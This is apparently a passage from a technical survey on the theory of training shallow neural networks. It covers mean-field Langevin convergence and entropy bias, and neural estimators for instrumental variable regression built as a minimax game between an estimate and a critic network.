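The noise level $\lambda$ thus becomes a regularisation strength. The minimiser $\nu_\lambda$ has a density proportional to $\exp(-V_{\nu_\lambda}(\theta)/\lambda)$. If there were no data, this would be a normal distribution with variance $\lambda/(2\lambda')$ in each coordinate. The data shift it towards neurons whose outputs correlate with the remaining residuals. Weight decay and entropy together equal $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that normal distribution, up to a constant. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi)=\int\nu\log(\nu/\pi)$, measures how far $\nu$ is from $\pi$.)

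### Why convergence is exponential but can be slow

Let $G_t$ be the gap between the regularised objective at time $t$ and its minimum, where time means step size multiplied by the number of steps. Let $\pi_t$ be the distribution proportional to $\exp(-V_{\nu_t}/\lambda)$, which the neurons would settle into if $V$ stopped changing. The rate of descent is

$$\frac{dG_t}{dt}=-\lambda^2\int\Big\|\nabla\log\frac{\nu_t}{\pi_t}\Big\|^2d\nu_t.$$

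A log-Sobolev inequality with constant $\alpha$ states that the integral is at least $2\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_t\|\pi_t)$. Convexity of $F$ gives $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_t\|\pi_t)\ge G_t$. Combining the three,

$$\frac{dG_t}{dt}\le-2\alpha\lambda G_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad G_t\le e^{-2\alpha\lambda t}G_0.$$

*Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression* (Chen, Nitanda and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to two 2022 papers, one by Atsushi Nitanda and colleagues and one by Lénaïc Chizat. The 2025 paper extends the method to instrumental variables.

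The difficulty is the size of $\alpha$. If $V$ has several valleys, neurons must cross the barriers between them, and noise of strength $\lambda$ takes a time of about $e^{H/\lambda}$ to cross a barrier of height $H$. Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda (2023), in *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, give the bound

$$\alpha\ge\frac{\lambda'}{\lambda}e^{-4R/\lambda},$$

where $R$ is the largest absolute value of the data term in $V$. With $R=1$ and $\lambda'=\lambda$, the guarantees are:

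| Noise level $\lambda$ | Lower bound on $\alpha$ | Time that suffices to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 19 |
| 0.1 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $8\times10^{17}$ |
| 0.01 | $2\times10^{-174}$ | $2\times10^{175}$ |

*Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Nitanda, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this exponential slowdown as inevitable in general, but a particular regression problem may be much easier than the bound suggests.

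### Finite width and finite steps

A real network has finitely many neurons, whose random movements affect one another through the shared output. Suzuki and colleagues bound the resulting error in the objective by a term of order $\lambda/(\alpha m)$ plus a term of order $1/m$. With $\alpha$ exponentially small, the width $m$ must be exponentially large to keep the first term small.

Nitanda and colleagues remove $\alpha$ from the width term. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the expected gap per neuron is at most

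$$\frac Bm+\frac{\delta_\eta}{\alpha\lambda}+e^{-\alpha\lambda\eta t}G_0,$$

where $\delta_\eta$ is proportional to $\eta$ for small steps. The improvement comes from looking at one neuron at a time. If $|h|\le R$, replacing one neuron changes the network's output by at most $2R/m$, and the curvature of the squared error then contributes at most $4R^2/m^2$. Over $m$ neurons this adds up to $B/m$ with $B=4R^2$. (The paper's own example has a quarter of this value, because it counts only one of the two neurons in the exchange.) For $R=1$ and 1,000 neurons, the width term is 0.004.

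The step-size term still contains $1/\alpha$, so the steps must be exponentially small. Suzuki and colleagues need on the order of $1/(\lambda\alpha^2\varepsilon)$ steps to bring the optimisation part of the gap below $\varepsilon$. At $\lambda=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about $5\times10^{37}$ steps, ignoring constants. They also allow stochastic gradients, which reduce the computation per step but do not remove the dependence on $\alpha$.

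A small gap in the objective does not immediately give accurate predictions when $\lambda$ is small. Nitanda and colleagues bound the expected squared difference between the trained network and its infinite-width limit at any input by

$$\frac{4R^2}{m}+8R^2\sqrt{\frac{B}{\lambda m}},$$

once training has run long enough with small enough steps. For $R=1$ and $\lambda=0.001$, getting this below 0.01 takes about 2.6 billion neurons. Averaging several independently trained networks reduces the error further.

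### Entropy as regularisation bias

Entropy adds regularisation bias because it prevents all the neurons from gathering at one point, where the entropy term would be infinite. Suppose that the target is a single neuron, $\sigma(w^*\cdot x)$, and that every neuron in the network has a weight vector of length 1. To approximate the target, spread the neurons over a small patch of the sphere with radius $\varepsilon$ around $w^*$. The squared error is then at most of order $\varepsilon^2$. Relative to the uniform distribution, the entropy term is about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The comparison argument gives

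$$\mathcal E(f_\lambda)\le C\varepsilon^2+C\lambda d\log(1/\varepsilon),$$

and choosing $\varepsilon^2=\lambda d$ makes the bias of order $\lambda d\log(1/(\lambda d))$. Halving the noise thus roughly halves the bound on the bias, but it squares the exponential factor in the guaranteed training time.

### Targets with proved rates

Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, prove statistical rates for this kind of network. The inputs are standard normal, the noise is bounded, and the activation $\sigma$ is bounded with three bounded derivatives. The network is a plain average of neurons without biases or output weights, and training moves only their directions. If the target is a single neuron with the same activation, the limit of training satisfies, with high probability,

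$$\mathcal E(\hat f)\le C\Big[\frac{d\log(dn)}{n}+\lambda d\Big(2+\log\frac1{\lambda d}\Big)\Big].$$

The second term is the entropy bias. With $\lambda=1/n$, the rate is $d/n$ up to logarithms, the same as for estimating $d$ parameters when the form of the target is known. For a weighted average of $M$ such neurons, the rate is $Md/n$. The constant depends on how well separated their directions are and may grow quickly with $M$, unless the directions are nearly perpendicular.

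Methods with fixed features do worse on these targets. Let $k$ be the lowest positive degree in the expansion of $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution. According to Shang and colleagues, kernel methods with random features have an error of at least order $s^2d^k/n$, where $s^2$ is the noise variance. For $d=100$, $k=2$, $s=1$ and $n=10^6$ observations, this bound is 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for the trained network, ignoring constants and logarithms.

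The statistical bound also holds at $\lambda=0$, so entropy is not needed to prevent overfitting here. An average of bounded neurons always stays within the range of $\sigma$. If each response has probability $q$ of falling outside that range, the chance that any such network fits all $n$ responses is at most $(1-q)^n$. The noise only helps the optimisation, and at $\lambda=1/n$ the guaranteed training time is of order $e^{Cn}$, which is about $2\times10^{434}$ for $C=1$ and $n=1{,}000$.

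Consistency alone requires much less time. With $\lambda=C/\log n$, the factor $e^{C/\lambda}$ equals $n$, so the guaranteed training time is polynomial in $n$. The entropy bias still goes to zero, but only at the order of $d\log\log n/\log n$. For $C=1$, $d=4$ and a million observations, the bias term is 0.94 before its constant, which is too large for the bound to be useful for most bounded targets. Shang and colleagues conjecture that the true training time is polynomial in $1/\lambda$ for targets made of several neurons. They already know that the final distribution concentrates around the target's directions, but their current proof does not use this.

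None of these theorems gives a rate for general Hölder or Sobolev targets. Shang and colleagues show that, for every Sobolev order, there is a target that varies in only one direction and that the network cannot approximate arbitrarily well. Their counterexample uses fixed limits of $A$ on the output weights and $W$ on the length of the inner weights. If the slope of $\sigma$ is at most 1, the network's slope in any direction is at most $AW$. The linear target $(AW+1)x_1$ has derivatives of every order, yet the L2 error cannot fall below 1. This error therefore comes from the fixed limits on the weights, not from a lack of smoothness or a failure of training.

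For networks with biases, letting $A$ grow slowly with $n$ should restore consistency for continuous targets. The data term in $V$ can then be of order $A^2$, so the time bound becomes $e^{CA^2/\lambda}$. Keeping this bound polynomial in $n$ requires $A^2/\lambda$ to be at most of order $\log n$, which would again give a very slow rate. Shang and colleagues say they can prove minimax rates for averages of several neurons when training also changes the biases and output weights, but they leave the proof to a sequel.

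Nitanda and colleagues point to another application, classifying parities, where the label is the product of the signs of $k$ input coordinates. An earlier theorem on this problem required a number of neurons exponential in $d$, and their width bound removes that requirement.

### Kernels that adapt to the target

The network's kernel shows why moving the features helps. At any time during training, the neurons define the kernel

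$$k_\nu(x,x')=\int\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\,d\nu(w).$$

It starts out treating all directions alike. As the neurons gather around the target's directions $w_1,\dots,w_M$, it changes by an amount that does not vanish with $n$. A neuron close to $w_j$ satisfies

$$\sigma(w\cdot x)\approx\sigma(w_j\cdot x)+\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,(w-w_j)\cdot x,$$

so the trained network lies close to a space of dimension at most $M(d+1)$. Estimating that many coefficients costs an error of order $Md/n$, which is the rate in the theorem.

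Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that a theory of neural networks needs such adaptive kernels, because the NTK theory cannot describe feature learning. They proposed studying feature learning in a Gaussian sequence model, where one observes each coefficient of the target with independent noise of variance $s^2/n$. Learnable rotations and rescalings of the coefficients represent the changing features.

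A small calculation shows what rescaling can achieve. Write the estimate of the $j$-th coefficient as a product $a_jb_j$, starting from $a_j=\sqrt{\mu_j}$ and $b_j=0$, and let $z_j$ be its observed value. If gradient flow on $\frac12(z_j-a_jb_j)^2$ changes only $b_j$, this is kernel gradient flow with the fixed eigenvalue $\mu_j$. If it changes both factors, the product $p=a_jb_j$ soon follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx2p\,(z_j-p),$$

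for positive $z_j$, so larger coefficients grow faster. With $\mu_j=10^{-6}$, the times needed to fit half of a coefficient are:

| Observed value | Fixed kernel | Adaptive kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (mostly signal) | 690,000 | 15 |
| 0.01 (typical noise at $n=10{,}000$, $s=1$) | 690,000 | 530 |

The fixed kernel fits the signal and the noise at the same speed, so no stopping time can separate them. With the adaptive kernel, training can stop at time 50, when it has fitted the signal but almost none of the noise. Li and colleagues present their model as a prototype and do not claim that it describes how networks train or guarantees a rate for them.

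## Neural estimation of structural equations by a two-player game

Regression estimates the average response among cases observed with a given input. Economists often want to know what the response would be if someone set the input, which can differ from that average when hidden causes affect both input and response. Liao and colleagues estimate such causal functions by training two wide networks against each other, and prove a convergence rate for the estimator in the kernel regime.

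### Supply, demand and instruments

Suppose that the price $P$ and the quantity sold $Q$ of a product satisfy

$$Q=10-P+U_1\ \ \text{(demand)},\qquad P=Q+W+U_2\ \ \text{(supply)},$$

where $W$ measures how far producers' input costs are above average, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unobserved shocks. All three are independent with mean zero. Each observed pair solves both equations at once, so

$$P=\frac{10+W+U_1+U_2}{2},\qquad Q=\frac{10-W+U_1-U_2}{2}.$$

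Demand falls by one unit when the price rises by one, but a regression of $Q$ on $P$ does not recover this slope. If $W$ and $U_2$ have variance 1 and $U_1$ has variance 2, the covariance of $P$ and $Q$ is $(-1+2-1)/4=0$ and the regression line is flat. This happens because high prices often reflect strong demand, which offsets the drop in purchases that high prices cause. A government that relied on the flat line would expect a 10% sales tax to leave sales at 5 units, but under the two equations, without shocks, sales would fall to $10/2.1\approx4.76$.

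Input costs solve this problem because they affect demand only through the price. A one-unit rise in $W$ raises the average price by 1/2 and lowers the average quantity by 1/2, so the ratio of the quantity change to the price change is the correct slope of $-1$. A variable like $W$ is called an instrument. It must influence the input, affect the response only through the input, and be unrelated to the hidden causes. Chen and colleagues give a medical example, in which the price of cigarettes is an instrument for the effect of smoking on lung disease.

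In general, the model is

$$Y=f^*(X)+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbf E[\varepsilon\mid Z]=0,$$

with instrument $Z$. The structural function $f^*$ is now the target. The error $\varepsilon$ may be correlated with $X$, so $f^*(x)$ is usually not the conditional mean of $Y$ given $X=x$. Averaging both sides over all cases with the same value of $Z$ removes the error and leaves

$$Af^*=b,\qquad (Af)(z)=\mathbf E[f(X)\mid Z=z],\quad b(z)=\mathbf E[Y\mid Z=z].$$

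If $Z=X$, the operator $A$ changes nothing and the problem is ordinary regression.

### Why inverting the operator is unstable

Let the three variables in the example be normal, so that $P-5$ and $W$ are standard normal with correlation 1/2. Let $h_j$ be the Hermite polynomial of degree $j$, scaled to mean square 1. The operator turns $h_j(P-5)$ into $2^{-j}h_j(W)$, so it shrinks $h_{10}$ by a factor of 1,024 and $h_{20}$ by a factor of about a million. Recovering $f^*$ from $b$ means reversing this, so an error of 0.001 in the tenth coefficient of $b$ becomes an error of about 1 in $f^*$.

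The shrinkage factors are the singular values $\sigma_j$ of $A$. They never exceed 1, because averaging cannot increase a function's norm. If $A$ is compact and has infinitely many non-zero singular values, they fall to zero and the inverse amplifies some errors without limit, which makes the problem ill-posed. The problem is worse when the singular values fall faster. *Demystifying Spectral Feature Learning for Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) adds that $A$ must also be estimated from the data.

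A smooth relation between instrument and input makes the inverse problem more ill-posed. *On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2026) uses a theorem of Birman and Solomyak to show that, in this setting, a joint density with Sobolev smoothness $s$ has singular values of order $j^{-s/d}$ or smaller.

The standard remedy is Tikhonov regularisation, which minimises

$$L(f)=\frac12\|Af-b\|^2+\frac\lambda2\|f\|^2,$$

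where $\|\cdot\|$ is the root mean square over the distribution of $X$ or $Z$. The minimiser $f_\lambda$ multiplies the $j$-th coefficient of $b$ by $\sigma_j/(\sigma_j^2+\lambda)$. This factor is never larger than $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, so at $\lambda=0.01$ errors in $b$ grow at most fivefold. The drawback is the usual regularisation bias.

### From a nested average to a game

Gradient descent on $L$ is difficult because $A$ puts one average inside the square of another. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, the gradient of the main term is

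$$\mathbf E\Big[\mathbf E[f(X)-Y\mid Z]\cdot\mathbf E[\nabla_\theta f(X)\mid Z]\Big].$$

An unbiased estimate of this product needs two independent observations with the same $Z$, which samples almost never contain when the instrument is continuous. Using one observation for both factors gives the gradient of the ordinary regression loss, $\frac12\mathbf E|f(X)-Y|^2$, so the estimator converges to the wrong function.

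A simple identity removes the square. For any number $v$,

$$\frac12v^2=\max_u\Big\{vu-\frac12u^2\Big\},$$

with the maximum at $u=v$. Apply this at every $z$ to $v=(Af-b)(z)$, so that $u$ becomes a function of the instrument. Since $u(Z)$ is fixed once $Z$ is known, $\mathbf E[(Af)(Z)u(Z)]=\mathbf E[f(X)u(Z)]$, and likewise $\mathbf E[b(Z)u(Z)]=\mathbf E[Yu(Z)]$. Minimising $L$ is therefore the same as solving

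$$\min_f\max_u\ \phi(f,u),\qquad \phi(f,u)=\mathbf E\Big[(f(X)-Y)\,u(Z)-\frac12u(Z)^2+\frac\lambda2f(X)^2\Big].$$

The nested average has disappeared, so a single observation gives an unbiased gradient. One player chooses $f$ and the other chooses a critic $u$. The best critic is $Af-b$, which is positive at values of the instrument where $f$ overpredicts on average.

The game extends the generalised method of moments, a standard tool of econometrics. If $u$ must be a combination of fixed functions $g_1,\dots,g_k$ of the instrument, the maximum over $u$ is a weighted sum of products of the moments $\mathbf E[(Y-f(X))g_j(Z)]$, and the generalised method of moments minimises that sum. In the example, choosing $g_1=1$, $g_2=W$, a linear $f$ and no penalty recovers the slope $-1$. Liao and colleagues replace the fixed functions with a second network, so the user need not choose them.

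### Training both networks

Both players are shallow ReLU networks with the layout that Hu and colleagues used for penalised regression, again with fixed output signs and no biases. The inner weights start as normal variables with variance $1/d$. Training may move each network's inner weights a total distance of at most $B$.

Let $\theta$ and $\omega$ be the weights of $f$ and $u$. With step size $\eta$ and the observation $(X_s,Y_s,Z_s)$, step $s$ is

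$$\theta\leftarrow\Pi\big[\theta-\eta\,(u(Z_s)+\lambda f(X_s))\,\nabla_\theta f(X_s)\big],$$
$$\omega\leftarrow\Pi\big[\omega+\eta\,(f(X_s)-Y_s-u(Z_s))\,\nabla_\omega u(Z_s)\big].$$

Here $\Pi$ projects weights outside the allowed ball to the nearest point in it. The update for $\omega$ is an ordinary regression step that fits $f(X)-Y$ as a function of $Z$. The update for $\theta$ lowers $f$ at inputs where the critic is positive. The final estimate $\bar f$ is the average of the functions $f_1,\dots,f_t$ produced during training.

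Each step uses a fresh observation, so the number of steps $t$ (which Liao and colleagues write as $T$) equals the sample size $n$. The gradients are unbiased for the population objective, so one bound covers both estimation and optimisation error. The method avoids splitting the sample, which some earlier neural methods required. The theorems do not cover several passes over the same data.

### The optimisation theorem

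Suppose that inputs and instruments lie in the unit ball, that responses are bounded, and that neither $X$ nor $Z$ concentrates near any hyperplane through the origin. For fixed $B$, $\lambda\le1$ and a step size of order $n^{-1/2}$, Liao and colleagues prove that

$$L(\bar f)-\min_fL(f)\ \le\ C\big(n^{-1/2}+m^{-1/4}\big),$$

where the minimum is over networks in the allowed ball. The bound holds on average over the initial weights, with any chosen probability over the data. It also requires a closedness assumption: for every network $f$ in its ball, the ideal critic $Af-b$ must be a network in the critic's ball.

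The width term comes from the gap between $f$ and its linear approximation $\hat f$ around the initial weights. As in Hu and colleagues' proof, only neurons that have switched on or off at $x$ contribute to it. If training moves the $k$-th neuron's weights by $\Delta_k$, the probability of a switch is at most of order $\|\Delta_k\|/\|w_k(0)\|$, because the data do not concentrate near hyperplanes. The squared movements add up to at most $B^2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average share of switched neurons is of order $B/\sqrt m$. (The constant contains the mean of $1/\|w_k(0)\|^2$, which is finite only for $d\ge3$.) Each switched neuron contributes at most $2\|\Delta_k\|/\sqrt m$ to the gap, and a second use of Cauchy–Schwarz gives

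$$\mathbf E|f-\hat f|^2\le4B^2\cdot(\text{average share switched})=O\Big(\frac{B^3}{\sqrt m}\Big).$$

The typical gap is the square root of this, which is of order $m^{-1/4}$.

The other term comes from online learning, the study of sequential decisions against changing losses. Let $\varepsilon_f$ be the regret of the first player, meaning the average loss of $f_1,\dots,f_n$ minus the average loss of the best single network against the same critics. Define $\varepsilon_u$ in the same way for the critic. Then

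$$L(\bar f)\le\max_u\frac1n\sum_s\phi(f_s,u)\le\frac1n\sum_s\phi(f_s,u_s)+\varepsilon_u\le\min_f\frac1n\sum_s\phi(f,u_s)+\varepsilon_u+\varepsilon_f\le\min_fL(f)+\varepsilon_u+\varepsilon_f.$$

The leftmost step uses closedness and the convexity of $\phi$ in $f$. The rightmost step holds because $\phi(f,u) \le L(f)$ for every critic $u$. Two players with small regret therefore end up close to the solution of the game, even though each follows only its own gradient.

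For the linearised networks, each player's loss is convex in its own weights. Gradient descent on convex losses has a regret of at most $B^2/(2\eta n)+\eta G^2/2$, where $G$ bounds the length of the gradients. Here $G$ is of order $B$, so a step size of $n^{-1/2}$ gives $B^2/\sqrt n$. Random noise in the gradients adds a term of the same order. The real updates use gradients of the actual networks, and correcting for this adds $B^{5/2}/m^{1/4}$. (The printed theorem has lower powers of $B$ in the terms that depend on $n$, apparently because its regret lemma omits two squares. With $B$ fixed, the rate is the same.)

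The two terms balance at a width of order $n^2$, or a million neurons for $n=1{,}000$, ignoring constants. Most kernel-regime theorems for ReLU networks require far wider networks. This proof needs less width because it doesn't require the network to fit the sample, and so doesn't depend on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. For deeper networks, the width term becomes $m^{-1/6}$, up to logarithms, with a constant that grows like the sixth power of the depth. The two terms then balance at a width of about $n^3$.

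### From the objective to the structural function

As noted earlier, closeness of $Af$ to $b$ does not make $f$ close to $f^*$, but the penalty helps. Since $L$ is quadratic and $f_\lambda$ minimises it over all functions,

$$L(f)-L(f_\lambda)=\frac12\|A(f-f_\lambda)\|^2+\frac\lambda2\|f-f_\lambda\|^2.$$

In directions with tiny singular values, the term with $A$ is almost zero and only the penalty term remains. This is strong convexity with constant $\lambda$, and it gives

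$$\|\bar f-f_\lambda\|^2\le\frac2\lambda\big(L(\bar f)-L(f_\lambda)\big).$$

The optimisation theorem bounds the right-hand side if $f_\lambda$ is itself a network in the ball, which Liao and colleagues assume.

What remains is the regularisation bias. Liao and colleagues assume the source condition with $\mu_j=\sigma_j^2$ and $\beta=2r$, so the earlier ridge bound on the squared bias becomes a constant times $\lambda^{\min(\beta,2)}$. Together,

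$$\|\bar f-f^*\|^2\le C\Big[\lambda^{\min(\beta,2)}+\frac1\lambda\big(n^{-1/2}+m^{-1/4}\big)\Big].$$

For $\beta\le2$, the two terms are equal when $\lambda=(n^{-1/2}+m^{-1/4})^{1/(\beta+1)}$, and the L2 error is then of order

$$\big(n^{-1/2}+m^{-1/4}\big)^{\beta/(\beta+1)}.$$

With $n=10^8$ observations and width $m=10^{16}$, the bracket in the consistency theorem equals 0.0002. Ignoring constants, $\beta=1$ gives $\lambda\approx0.014$ and an error of about 0.014, while $\beta=2$ gives $\lambda\approx0.058$ and an error of about 0.0034. At four bytes per weight, each of the two networks would take up 120 petabytes for $d=3$. Choosing $\lambda$ also requires knowing $\beta$. Assuming $\beta=2$ when it is actually 1 would give a bias term of 0.058, four times as large as necessary.

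Even in the best case, with $m\ge n^2$, the rate is only $n^{-1/3}$. Ill-posedness only partly explains this. In ordinary regression, $A$ is the identity and all its singular values equal 1, but the same calculation still gives $n^{-1/3}$, whereas Hu and colleagues' penalised network has an exponent above 1/2 for targets in the NTK's Hilbert space. The term $\frac12\|A(f-f_\lambda)\|^2$ then controls the error by itself, so dividing by $\lambda$ loosens the bound unnecessarily. Bennett, Newey and colleagues (2023), in *Source Condition Double Robust Inference on Functionals of Inverse Problems*, likewise attribute the slow rate to an analysis that does not fully use strong convexity.

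### Smoothness relative to the operator

The exponent $\beta$ measures the target against the singular values of $A$, so the same function can be smooth for one instrument and rough for another. Suppose that the singular functions oscillate like sines and cosines and that $\sigma_j$ is of order $j^{-s/d}$. A target with Sobolev smoothness $p$ then satisfies the source condition with $\beta$ of about $p/s$. Here is the result for $p=2$, without constants and with $m=n^2$:

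| Smoothness $s$ of the joint density | $\beta$ | Rate | Error at $n=10^8$ | Factor of data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.0034 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.014 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.2 | $n^{-1/12}$ | 0.24 | 4,096 |

The normal example is worse than any row of the table because its singular values fall exponentially. Polynomial demand curves satisfy the source condition for every $\beta$ because they have finitely many non-zero coefficients, but a demand curve with a kink at the average price does not satisfy it for any $\beta>0$. The squared bias for this curve falls only like $(\log 1/\lambda)^{-3/2}$, so reducing $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces it by a factor of about 2.8. *Honest Confidence Sets in Nonparametric IV Regression and Other Ill-Posed Models* (2016) makes the same point for a related source condition, which requires the target to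 have a finite expansion or be analytic when the singular values fall exponentially. This requirement is stronger than having derivatives of every order.

As in ordinary regression, the bias goes to zero even without a source condition if $A$ is injective, meaning that different functions have different averages. Choosing $\lambda=n^{-1/4}$ and $m=n^2$ then makes the other term go to zero too. Injectivity is essential. For example, if the instrument takes only two values, $b$ consists of two numbers, and no method can recover a whole curve from them.

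The consistency theorem also assumes that $A$ is compact, which excludes the realistic version of the market example. Demand usually depends on consumers' income as well as the price, so income is both an input and an instrument. The operator then leaves every function of income unchanged, so infinitely many singular values equal 1 and $A$ is not compact. Liao and colleagues state that their consistency theorem therefore covers only plain instrumental variable regression, and they leave the stability of the market model open. The obstacle looks technical, because the strong convexity step does not use compactness and Bennett and colleagues state the bias bound under a source condition that makes sense without it.

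Some related models are easier. With panel data, where the same units appear in several periods, differencing across periods gives an equation $(A-I)f=b$, where $I$ is the identity. If $A$ is compact, the singular values of $A-I$ approach 1 instead of 0, so the solution is stable once it is unique. In the stationary version, $f$ is unique only up to a constant. The optimisation theorem covers both the panel model and the market model.

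### What the networks must be able to represent

The assumption that $f_\lambda$ is a network in the ball implicitly imposes a second smoothness condition on the target. At large width, the ball is approximately the set of functions that differ from the initial function by a function of norm at most $B$ in the NTK's Hilbert space. The assumption must hold with the same $B$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Since $f_\lambda$ converges to $f^*$, and a limit of functions with norm at most $B$ also has norm at most $B$, $f^*$ must also lie in this set. The difference between $f^*$ and the initial function therefore needs about $d/2$ derivatives, as in Hu and colleagues' theorem, however well-behaved $A$ is.

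Taken literally, the assumption rules out most targets. Each network is piecewise linear, while $f_\lambda$ is usually curved, so the two can be equal only in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, the random initial function is too rough for the NTK's space once $d\ge3$, so the network would need an initialisation with zero output, like that of Zhou and colleagues. The missing biases are again a limitation, because a network with price as its only input is linear on each side of zero and passes through the origin, whatever its width, so it cannot represent the intercept of a demand curve.

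Liao and colleagues note that approximation terms could replace both this assumption and closedness. These terms matter more here than in ordinary regression because they are also divided by $\lambda$ in the strong convexity argument. If the best available critic differs from $Af-b$ by a root mean square of $\epsilon$, the maximum over critics is $\epsilon^2/2$ below its ideal value, and the L2 error grows by an amount of order $\epsilon^2/\lambda$. In the example with $\beta=1$, keeping this increase below the error of 0.014 requires $\epsilon^2$ to be at most 0.0002. If $B$ grows slowly enough with $n$, and $\lambda$ falls slowly enough, the argument with approximation terms should still give consistency for rougher targets, but not the stated rate.

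Closedness also conflicts with the source condition. A strongly smoothing $A$ turns every $f$ into a smooth function, which a network with small weight movement can represent. But the singular values of $A$ then fall quickly, which makes the source condition more restrictive on the target. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Instrumental Variable Regression and $L_2$ Convergence Guarantees without Identification or Closedness*, point out this conflict and consider it a weakness of theories that need both conditions.

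For this algorithm the conflict is milder than it seems, because the rate requires much less than closedness. Let $u_\lambda=Af_\lambda-b$ be the ideal critic of $f_\lambda$. The pair $(f_\lambda,u_\lambda)$ solves the game over all functions, and because $\phi$ is quadratic,

$$\phi(f_s,u_\lambda)-\phi(f_\lambda,u_s)=\frac\lambda2\|f_s-f_\lambda\|^2+\frac12\|u_s-u_\lambda\|^2.$$

If the two players can choose $f_\lambda$ and $u_\lambda$, the left side averaged over training is at most $\varepsilon_f+\varepsilon_u$. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the same bound on the distance to $f_\lambda$ as before. The critic's network therefore has to represent only $u_\lambda$ at the chosen $\lambda$, not $Af-b$ for every $f$ in the ball.

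Evaluating $\bar f$ exactly requires storing all $n$ networks from training. Liao and colleagues suggest picking one of them at random instead, and claim that its expected objective gap has the same bound. Their regret argument does not prove this, because it compares the critics with one fixed alternative, while the objective of each $f_s$ involves its own best critic. But the identity above bounds the average of $\|f_s-f_\lambda\|^2$ directly, so a randomly chosen network still has an expected L2 error of the order given in the consistency theorem.

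## Later neural estimators for instrumental variable regression

The theorems of Liao and colleagues cover networks whose features hardly change during training, and they assume that those networks can represent both the penalised solution and its ideal critic. Four later papers each relax at least one of these restrictions. Only one of these papers bounds the L2 error of the structural function itself, and it assumes that training finds the global minimum.

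### Three kinds of guarantee

A theorem about an estimate $f$ of the structural function $f^*$ can bound any of three quantities. The L2 error $\|f-f^*\|^2$ is the one that matters for consistency. The projected error $\|A(f-f^*)\|^2$ compares the two functions only after averaging each over cases with the same instrument value. The third quantity is the gradient of the training objective with respect to the weights, and a bound on it is called a stationarity bound.

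The market example with normal variables shows how far apart these can be. There, $A$ shrinks the tenth Hermite polynomial by a factor of 1,024. Suppose that $f$ is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, and that only the tenth weight is wrong, by 1. For the objective $\frac12\|Af-b\|^2$, the three quantities are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| L2 error | 1 |
| Projected error | $2^{-20}\approx10^{-6}$ |
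| Squared gradient | $2^{-40}\approx10^{-12}$ |

When a model is non-linear in its weights, the gradient can also vanish at a saddle point or a poor local minimum, so even the projected error need not be small at a stationary point.

### The game with moving features

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Mean-Field Analysis of Neural Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent for Functional Minimax Optimization*, study the same game between an estimate and a critic, but let the features change. Both players are shallow networks of the form

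$$f(x)=\frac{\kappa}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m\phi(x,\theta_k),$$

where $\theta_k$ contains the weights of one neuron and $\kappa$ is a scaling parameter. Setting $\kappa=\sqrt m$ gives the kernel regime, and $\kappa=1$ gives the usual mean-field regime. Both networks take a gradient step at the same time, using one fresh observation.

The analysis concerns the limit of infinite width and continuous time. In this limit, training approaches a stationary point of the game at the rate

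$$O\Big(\frac1t+\frac1\kappa\Big),$$

where $t$ is now the training time. A rough calculation explains the two terms. Since the output contains the factor $\kappa$, the neurons only need to move a distance of about $D/\kappa$ to represent the solution, for some constant $D$. If the output were linear in the neurons' weights, the squared distance to the solution would fall in proportion to the remaining gap in the game. Curvature disturbs this by an amount of order $\kappa(D/\kappa)^2=D^2/\kappa$. With time scaled so that the speed at which $f$ changes does not depend on $\kappa$, adding up the decrease gives an average gap of at most $D^2/(2t)+C/\kappa$.

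As in the work of Liao and colleagues, a small gap ensures that $f$ is accurate only when the regulariser is strongly convex, such as a multiple of $f(X)^2$. With such a regulariser, the network converges to the global solution of the regularised game at the same rate.

The abstract's claim that this finds the solution to the functional equation is too strong for a fixed penalty. Zhu and colleagues note that the solution of the game equals the structural function when $\lambda=0$, but the penalty then no longer provides strong convexity. For $\lambda>0$ the limit is $f_\lambda$, so the guarantee concerns the L2 distance to a biased version of the target. Consistency would require letting $\lambda$ go to zero while $t$ and $\kappa$ grow fast enough to compensate. The strong convexity argument in the previous section suggests they must grow faster than $1/\lambda$.

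Allowing the features to move adds the term $1/\kappa$ to the error bound. The distribution of the neurons moves a distance of order $1/\kappa$ from its initial state, however wide the network is. In the kernel regime this distance vanishes as the width grows, so a fixed $\kappa$ allows more feature learning. But the error bound goes to zero only if $\kappa$ goes to infinity, and then the movement vanishes too. At $\kappa=100$, the error term and the distance moved are both about 0.01, ignoring constants. At $\kappa=1$, the features can change substantially, but the bound does not establish convergence to the solution.

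The number of observations also goes to infinity with the width $m$, because one unit of training time in the actual algorithm takes about $m$ steps, each with a new observation. The theorem therefore gives no rate in the sample size $n$.

### Two-stage regression with learned features

The classical alternative to a game is two-stage least squares. Suppose that one sample contains $n_1$ pairs $(X_i,Z_i)$ and another contains $n_2$ pairs $(Y_i,Z_i)$. For any candidate $f$, the first stage trains a network to predict $f(X)$ from the instrument, which gives an estimate $\hat Af$ of $Af$. The second stage chooses $f$ to minimise

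$$\frac1{n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}\big(Y_i-(\hat Af)(Z_i)\big)^2.$$

In 2021, Xu and colleagues introduced deep feature instrumental variable regression, which uses neural networks in both stages. Its features adapt to the data, but the stages depend on each other because every change in $f$ changes the first-stage problem.

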